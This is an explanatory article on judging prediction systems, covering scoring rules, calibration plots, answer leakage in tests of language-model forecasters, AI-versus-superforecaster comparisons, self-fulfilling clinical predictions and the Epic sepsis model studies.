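Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, isn't enough to make a system useful. A program that gave every patient on the ward a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but nurses would learn nothing about whom to check. They also need discrimination, which means that patients who go on to deteriorate get higher probabilities than patients who don't. A common measure compares a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated with a randomly chosen patient who stayed stable:

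discrimination = chance that the first had the higher probability + ½ × chance that the two were equal.

On this ranking measure, guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. If a flag counts as a higher probability than no flag, the random hospital alarm scores 50%. The selective alarm scores only 59%, because it misses 40 of the 50 patients who deteriorate. Dividing every probability by ten would leave the ranking, and so the score, unchanged. A supplier who quotes only this score has therefore given no evidence that events predicted at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

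A forecaster can be better calibrated than another but worse at discriminating between likely and unlikely outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One in five of those 10% forecasts comes true, so the second forecaster looks badly calibrated, but the list of front-runners is much more useful than giving every cardinal the same chance.

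### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score takes both qualities into account. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the average of

(p − y)².

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the papal example, the forecaster who gives every candidate a 1% chance scores 0.0099, while the one who gives the front-runners higher chances scores 0.0085, so the more useful forecaster gets the better score.

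A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21. Claiming 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

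The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the average of

y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. When an event fails to happen, a forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for a forecast of 90%. The logarithmic score doubles from −2.3 to −4.6, and a forecast of 100% would get minus infinity. An overseer who particularly fears confident errors should therefore look at the logarithmic score as well.

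Accuracy is not a strictly proper scoring rule. If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score, so overstating confidence doesn't lower a system's score.

Even a proper score can reward gambling if only the winner gets a prize. Suppose every question in a contest depends on one election with two equally likely results. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores 0 or 1, for a worse average of 0.5, but wins the contest half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximize the chance of winning. An overseer who buys the system at the top of a leaderboard may therefore get one that won by gambling. A second test period with different big events would help to reveal this.

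### Ten forecasts of 90%

Suppose a system makes ten forecasts of 90% and seven of the events happen. Each event that happens adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, to the total squared error, and each event that doesn't happen adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.5, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25.

| Forecast given all ten times | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
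| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |

The system did no better than someone who said 50% every time, and by the logarithmic score it did worse. A skill score expresses the comparison as a single number:

skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

A perfect system scores 1, and one that only matches the baseline scores 0. The ten forecasts have a skill of 0 relative to always saying 50%, and −0.19 relative to always saying 70%.

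In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, the overseer groups forecasts with the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's probability and the rate at which its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between the group's rate and the overall rate for all the events. Both averages weight each group by its share of the forecasts. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts those events.

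The ten forecasts form one group because the system gave every event the same probability. The calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The resolution is 0 because the forecasts didn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The total is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25.

The same calculation works for the hospital alarms if they show probabilities. Suppose the random alarm shows 80% for the patients it flags and 1% for the rest, while the selective alarm shows 50% and 4%.

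| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill relative to always saying 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Random alarm | 0.1138 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.1613 | −2.40 |
| Selective alarm | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0475 | 0.0434 | 0.09 |

The supplier could remove the random alarm's calibration error by making it show 5% for everyone, but no relabelling would give it any resolution. The alarm's Brier score of 0.16 also looks better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so the choice of baseline matters a lot when events are rare.

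Averaging scores across rare and common events can also hide skill at predicting the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 events that each have a 50% chance and 50 that each have a 5% chance. A system that predicts all the rare events perfectly but gives each of the others a 50% chance scores 0.125. A system that gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better. A hospital that cares most about rare emergencies should score them separately.

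### Setting the baseline beforehand

A 70% baseline is unfair for the ten forecasts because nobody could have known beforehand that seven of the events would happen. No other constant forecast can score better on a set of cases than the rate observed in them. If every event really had a 70% chance and a system always said so, it would score 0.21 on average. A baseline set afterwards to the observed rate would average 0.189 over ten cases, so a system that gave exactly the right probabilities would appear to have negative skill. With 1,000 cases, the baseline's advantage shrinks to a tenth of a percent.

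The ward can avoid the problem by setting the baseline from last year's patients. If staff already use a simple risk score, that score is an even better baseline, because a new system has to improve on what the ward would otherwise do.

### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows how often events happened (vertical axis) against their stated probability (horizontal axis). If luck played no part, a perfectly calibrated system's points would all fall on the diagonal. Forecasts seldom repeat the same probability exactly, so people usually group them into bins, such as 60% to 70%.

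When a bin holds few cases, its point can land a long way from the diagonal by luck.

| Number of 70% forecasts in the bin | Share that would usually come true if the system is calibrated |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% to 90% |
| 100 | 61% to 79% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

If a perfectly calibrated system makes ten forecasts at 90%, seven or fewer will come true about 7% of the time. Seven hits out of ten are no good reason to trust a system, but they don't prove that it is overconfident either. If only 70 out of 100 such forecasts came true, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

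If each of ten bins has a 5% chance of falling outside its expected range, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. The plot should show the number of cases in each bin and the range that luck would produce. Fewer bins with more cases in each are easier to read, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin. The overseer should choose the boundaries before seeing the results, since moving one afterwards can hide a point that fell outside its range.

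On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, a system might give only eight patients in a thousand a risk above 50%, too few to judge reliably whether those high predictions are right. The overseer can still add up all thousand probabilities and compare the total with the number of patients who deteriorated. If the probabilities add up to 80 and only 50 patients deteriorated, the predicted risks were too high on average.

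### Leaks in tests on past events

Waiting for a thousand outcomes takes time, so developers often test language models on events that have already happened. A model's training data may have included those outcomes, as with the trading strategies that failed after their models' training cutoffs.

Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, telling them to use only what people knew before January 2023. About 200 of the answers became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Among the models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the written explanations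 contained no reference to later events, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the others.

The older questions may have been easier. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past those months, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, they scored about the same. Leaked answers are therefore a likely explanation, but DeepSeek could also have learned more background news from those months without learning the answers.

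Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show how easily someone could confuse leaked answers with fresher background knowledge. They scored five leading models only on questions that were answered at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could be in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, a pattern that auditors usually interpret as leakage. They prove that scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations. An auditor needs other evidence, such as a similar model known not to have seen the answers, or a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied such tests to five models with suspicious scores and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they examined.

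Even a vague memory of the answer can inflate a model's score a lot. If the memory moves a forecast halfway from the probability the model would otherwise have given to the actual outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter, so the model gets 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would give.

A model tested on past events can find the answers if it searches the web. Developers try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages from before the event, and El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well that works. They ran date-limited Google searches for 393 settled questions and collected 38,879 pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were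 81% and 55%. One missile database, first published in 2017, listed launches up to 2023. The "related articles" box on a 2016 article mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

The percentages are approximate because a language model judged which pages leaked, and it agreed exactly with human judges on 76% of a sample. But the leaks had a large effect on forecasts. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly (lower is better). This is close to a worst case, because El Lahib and colleagues picked questions for which at least one page gave away the answer.

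Developers can block more of these leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies date filters to searches and other tools, screens the results with a second model, and blocks websites that announce the answers. But Paleka and colleagues point out that even the order of search results can leak information. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic.

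The choice of questions can give away answers too. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given that question in a 2025 test can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the testers already know the outcome. Similarly, a test limited to questions settled by 2024 can include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

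Some developers write questions after the events, using news reports, which mostly describe things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand, so a predictor can guess that the answer is yes. Even weak programs could get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that test right by exploiting such clues.

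Old hospital records can leak in the same way. If a doctor writes a note on Tuesday and files it under Monday, a system tested on Monday's file can "predict" Tuesday's collapse. The ward's log avoids this because it keeps an exact copy of what the alarm received at 8 a.m.

### How language models now compare with people

The best way to rule out leaked answers is to ask about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a computer generates the other half from sources such as economic statistics and conflict records. The benchmark compares AI forecasts with those of humans, including members of the public and superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

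In 2024, the median forecast from the public ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters. By autumn 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The best language model then had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Those are skill scores of 0.60 and 0.68 relative to always forecasting 50%. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

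By July 2026, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it were only as accurate as the superforecasters, there would be a 41% chance of a difference at least this large in the direction tested. This result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't establish it.

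The comparison is also indirect. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and that AI developers now know what kinds of questions to expect. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both complaints are reasonable. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

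Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the market's estimate for each market question, and some models copied it. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market estimate for 26 of 122 questions. Copying is sensible, but a good score then mostly reflects the skill of the people who produced the estimate. Paleka and colleagues had therefore recommended measuring how much a system improves on the human crowd.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, made that comparison for 527 entries. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The due-date price is a slightly harsher baseline than the price forecasters could have copied, which was ten days older and less accurate. The two strongest entries were Cassi's system, which beat the due-date price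 by 0.022 Brier points (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) but on only 57 questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, in a tournament with 50 questions, a forecaster with noisy probabilities would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison. Professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best AI systems based on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions cannot get a system onto the team. It then compares the team's combined forecast with that of ten professionals. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

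| Tournament | AI team's average score | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 (93 questions) | −20.03 | 95% interval −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 (99 questions) | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The first two rows come from Metaculus, and the last comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals' clear lead in 2025 had almost disappeared a year later. Individually, four of the ten still beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. An overseer can't assume that every AI forecaster will be this good. When Wilson combined all 274 systems in the summer tournament instead of the best ten, their score fell to −12.08.

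AI systems have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the interim standings of the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### What a good record can justify

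These systems are opaque. Cassi's combines several language models and has another analyse their reasoning, and outsiders can't follow how it arrives at 62% instead of 55%. But the record consists of hundreds of forecasts made before anyone knew the outcomes, scored by a fixed rule and compared with those of strong human forecasters. That is good reason to take the best systems about as seriously as a professional forecaster on ordinary political and economic questions. The hospital ward would still need a separate record before trusting them with its patients.

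Skill may not carry over even to other kinds of questions about the news. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute was preparing a new test.

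Forecasters may also be weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. That miss alone is weak evidence against the forecasters, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. Some experts he spoke to doubted that there was a problem.

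## Allowing for outcomes that the prediction changed or hid

A forecast of an election or a growth figure seldom has much effect on the result, so a forecaster's record is fairly direct evidence of skill. But hospital staff act on an alarm, and their response can change both what happens to the patient and what anyone finds out about the patient. The ward's log may therefore be complete and accurate and still give a misleading impression of how well the alarm predicts.

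### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Suppose doctors use a program to predict which unconscious patients will survive on life support, and they withdraw it from those with a poor prognosis. These patients then die, so every poor prognosis looks correct, including the wrong ones:

poor prognosis → doctors withdraw life support → patient dies → prediction counts as correct.

In an invented group of 200 patients, the program gives 100 a poor prognosis. If everyone stayed on life support, 30 of those 100 would survive, along with 60 of the other 100.

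| | Survivors among the 100 with a poor prognosis | Survivors among the 100 with a good prognosis | Program's ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays on life support | 30 | 60 | 65% |
| Doctors withdraw it after a poor prognosis | 0 | 60 | 86% |

The ranking score, which measures discrimination and is 50% for guessing, rises because every survivor now comes from the group with a good prognosis. Thirty people who would have lived have died, but nobody can tell which thirty, and anyone who monitors only accuracy will think the program has improved.

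A program that assigned prognoses at random would do almost as well. If everyone stayed on life support, 45 patients in each group would survive, and the ranking score would be 50%. If doctors withdrew life support from the group with a poor prognosis, the score would rise to 82%.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can harm patients while its ranking score stays the same or rises. Its example is radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in people with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap that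 the model predicted.

The proof applies whether or not the model was accurate beforehand. It covers only a simple situation, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. In that situation, simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced harmful models with rising scores even when the treatment had only moderate effects.

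Calibration is a better warning sign. The life-support program predicted that 30% of the first group would survive, and none did. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after deployment only if doctors treated patients as before or the change in treatment made no difference to outcomes. A model that changes outcomes should therefore lose some calibration. But if the hospital then retrained the program on the new data, the program would predict that nobody in the first group survives, and it would be right for as long as doctors kept withdrawing life support.

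### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good alarm can look bad for a similar reason:

flag → nurse treats the patient early → patient stays stable → flag counts as a false alarm.

The selective alarm flags 20 patients, 10 of whom would deteriorate without help. If nurses prevent eight of those deteriorations, the log shows two hits and 18 false alarms. The alarm then appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 50%, and it would look even less accurate if the nurses prevented more. With the random alarm, the same eight rescues would leave two hits in 200 flags, a rate of 1%. The rate among unflagged patients is 5%, so flagged patients would appear to be at lower risk.

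Geolitica made the same argument about police visits and crime. The argument is sometimes true, but an overseer can't accept it case by case, because a patient who gets fluids and recovers looks the same whether the fluids prevented a collapse or the patient was never going to collapse. If nurses gave fluids as a precaution to 30 patients the random alarm had wrongly flagged, and the ward counted those patients as rescued, 30 false alarms would be recorded as hits.

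A model's accuracy can fall after deployment because the model is helping patients, so a hospital that responds by switching it off may be removing a benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the meaning of a fall depends on what doctors did before. A falling ranking score indicates benefit if nobody used to get the treatment and doctors now give it to high-risk patients, but harm if everybody used to get it and doctors now give it only to high-risk patients. These rules hold in their simple setting, but a real hospital could not rely on them, because its doctors already treated some patients and not others.

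### Looking harder at flagged patients

Even when a flag has no effect on a patient's health, it can affect what staff discover:

flag → extra test → staff find a problem they would otherwise have missed → flag counts as correct.

Suppose 15% of all patients have a minor abnormality that only a blood test can detect. Staff test every patient the random alarm flags, but only one in three of the others.

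| | Flagged patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Have the abnormality | 30 (15%) | 120 (15%) |
| Get the test | 200 | 267 |
| Abnormality appears in the log | 30 (15%) | 40 (5%) |

In the log, flagged patients now appear to have three times the risk of the others, although the alarm chose them at random. Calculating how likely the gap is to arise by luck doesn't expose the error. If staff had checked everyone equally thoroughly, random flags would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries, and a longer log would make the false result look even more certain. Having someone who can't see the flags judge the outcomes doesn't help either, because 80 of the patients with the abnormality have no test result to judge.

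An overseer who counts only the patients who had the test will get the right rate only if staff chose whom to test at random. In that case, they would find 40 cases in 267 patients, or 15%. In practice, staff test people who look ill. If this led them to find 80 cases among the 267, the rate would be 30%, and flagged patients would seem to have half the risk of the others.

The hospital can correct for this by testing a random sample of the unflagged patients. A sample of 200 would turn up about 30 cases, the same as among the flagged patients, and would measure the difference between the groups to within about seven percentage points. A sample of 50 would require fewer tests but widen the margin to about 11 points. Either way, some patients would get a blood test that no doctor thought they needed. If the test is painful or risky, such as a biopsy, the hospital may have no acceptable way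 to take a random sample, and then it can't claim to know how many cases the alarm misses.

### Why poor judgment feels reliable

People make the same mistake about their own judgment. Earlier research had found that predictions in clinical settings often had little or no validity, and in 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people nevertheless remain confident in such predictions. In a later review, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarized their answer, that people can get favorable feedback even when their judgment is worthless.

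Hiring is a typical case. An employer sees how the successful applicants turn out but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. The employer also trains and encourages the people it hires, which makes them more likely to succeed. The success rate it sees is a sum of three things:

rate among those hired = rate among all applicants + gain from choosing well + gain from special treatment.

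Suppose 60% of all applicants would do the job well without help, and training raises that to 80%. An employer who hires 20 people at random and trains them will see about 16 succeed. The selection added nothing, but the employer can observe only the total, and 16 successes out of 20 feels like good judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth modeled this process formally and found that people could become and remain overconfident under a wide range of conditions. They add that people tend to remember outcomes as counts instead of proportions, because a proportion requires attention to the times when the outcome did not occur.

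Hogarth (2015) later described the general problem as a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they have to predict. The employer learns from people it has selected but has to predict for everyone who applies. A ward that follows up only flagged patients is in the same position.

Einhorn and Hogarth also describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and who gives those customers better service. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. To find out, he could give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his judgment was right all along, this test will cost him tips. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand this trade-off between income and learning would always choose to learn.

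### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

A system can also score well by picking up what staff already suspect:

patient falls ill → doctor suspects the illness and orders tests or drugs → system's score rises → diagnosis follows → prediction counts as correct.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems, whose model uses those records to calculate a risk score several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before any large independent test appeared.

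In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, about a third. The same number of random alerts would have caught about 460, so the model did better than chance. But it ranked a stay with sepsis above one without sepsis only 63% of the time, while Epic's fact sheet had given 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

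Most of the 843 patients were getting prompt treatment anyway. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which Healthcare Innovation describes as before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The hospital would have had to handle about 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. Epic also said that doctors "otherwise might have missed" the same 183 patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but caused more missed cases. It would not have changed the ranking score, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The two sides also used different resolution rules. One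 of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the illness began.

The 2021 test excluded predictions made after sepsis had begun, but doctors often act before a patient meets the formal definition. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. Their data covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, and 3,766 of them (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of those cases, at least one of these orders came before the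 patient met the definition.

| Predictions included | Ranking score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 87% | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 62% | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before doctors showed any suspicion | 47% | 5% | 20% |

The last two figures in the bottom row are what the ward's random alarm would get. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so part of its apparent predictive ability probably came from doctors having already started treatment.

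Some of the fall in accuracy occurs because the record contains less information early in a hospital stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments and the patient's history, but no doctors' orders. Its ranking score also fell, from 60% to 51%. The score of Epic's model fell further, by 15 points, which suggests that it relied more on what doctors were doing.

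Scoring only the predictions made before doctors suspected the condition is easy if the hospital has recorded the time of every order, but it discards a lot of evidence. It also treats every order as a sign of suspicion. Doctors sometimes order fluids for other reasons, so the rule probably excludes some predictions that came before any suspicion.

A model that scores poorly on this test may still be useful. In reply to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other hospitals had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis with the model, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could still speed up treatment, for instance by alerting a nurse or pharmacist. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports that a study at the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland found faster antibiotics and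 better outcomes with Epic's warnings. That study was randomized, so its result is stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals that chose the model with those that didn't. This finding and that of Kamran and colleagues can both be right, because the MetroHealth study measured how the alerts affected care, while Kamran and colleagues measured whether the alerts gave doctors new information.

### Epic's newer model

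Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Some of the researchers had also worked on the 2021 study. Ranking scores ranged from 82% to 92% across the systems, and fell only slightly, to between 80% and 90%, for predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion. The model's correct early alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors. The new version therefore passes the test that the old one failed, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

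Staff could see the new model's alerts during this study, so its predictions could have been self-fulfilling. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, and a patient who would otherwise have gone uncounted would then count as a hit. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the distortion was probably small, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived and staff had already been getting alerts from the old one.

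A study from the Tufts hospitals near Boston gives them some support. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. Staff could not see its scores, so their reactions to its alerts can't explain its ranking score of 86%, which is in the middle of the range from the other four systems. But Tuttle and colleagues did not separate the predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis from those made after, so some of the 86% could still reflect what the doctors already suspected.

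They also found that the ranking score depended heavily on how they calculated it. The 86% compares each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. Ward staff can't make that comparison because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. When the researchers instead tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the ranking score was 62%, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals temporarily silence repeat alerts, and with eight hours of silence the ranking score fell to 53%, close to guessing. Wong and colleagues got better results for individual predictions, between 75% and 86% over a four-hour window. Their hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients and Tufts had not, and the two teams did the calculation differently, so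 it's hard to say how much of the gap is real.

A prediction can also come before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis but after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition that Wong and colleagues used.

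None of these accuracy studies shows whether patients do better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compared 14,254 hospital encounters from after clinicians in one health system could see the model's output with 86,884 from before they could. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with 1.82% expected from the earlier records, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected. A drop in deaths of a third is large, but the later period lasted only four months, from August to December 2024, and fewer patients had sepsis in it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that anything else that changes at the same time can distort such comparisons.

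### Showing the predictions at random

The strongest remedy is to choose at random which staff see the predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing by caregiver, so that some doctors or nurses have access to the model and others don't. Randomizing by patient would be less reliable, because a nurse who sees alerts for half the patients may become more watchful with the other half too.

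The system keeps making predictions for all patients. When staff can't see a patient's predictions, those predictions can't change the outcome or prompt extra tests, so an overseer can score accuracy in that group without the first three distortions. The system could still repeat the doctors' own suspicions, so the overseer should again count only predictions made before any sign of those suspicions. The difference in outcomes between the two groups shows whether seeing the predictions helped.

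Such a trial needs many patients. Suppose the selective alarm reduces deteriorations from 50 to 42 per thousand patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual two-sided 5% significance threshold, the hospital needs about 21,500 patients. Patients on the same ward also tend to have slightly similar outcomes. If each ward contributes 100 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.01, the number of patients needed roughly doubles, to 43,000. A single hospital would probably have to join with others or run the trial for years.

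Half of those patients will also go without a warning that might have helped them. This is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the alarm works and before staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's model with the alerts switched off, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital should therefore randomize before it introduces an alarm everywhere.

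The ward's random alarm could pass such a trial. It sends nurses to 200 patients, 10 of whom are about to deteriorate. If the nurses prevent eight of those deteriorations, the alarm will appear to help as much as the selective one, which needs only 20 visits. The visits would help, but they would help just as much if the ward chose the patients at random without an alarm. To find out whether the alarm adds anything, the ward needs a third group, in which nurses visit the same number of patients chosen by lottery.

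## Testing whether overseers catch the system's errors

Even a good alarm is wrong about some patients, and a hospital that buys one usually counts on its staff to notice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns in a brief that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. A hospital can't tell from the alarm's record how often staff catch its errors, because the record only shows how often the alarm is wrong.

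### Two kinds of error, first studied in cockpits

Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is following automated advice against the evidence, and an omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. If a sensor slips off a patient's finger and triggers a low-oxygen alarm, a nurse who starts treatment even though the patient is pink and chatting makes a commission error. A nurse who walks past a grey, breathless patient because no alarm sounded makes an omission error.

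Staff can't catch every wrong prediction, because a patient with worrying readings may still stay stable. A test of automation bias therefore needs cases where the available evidence contradicts the system's advice.

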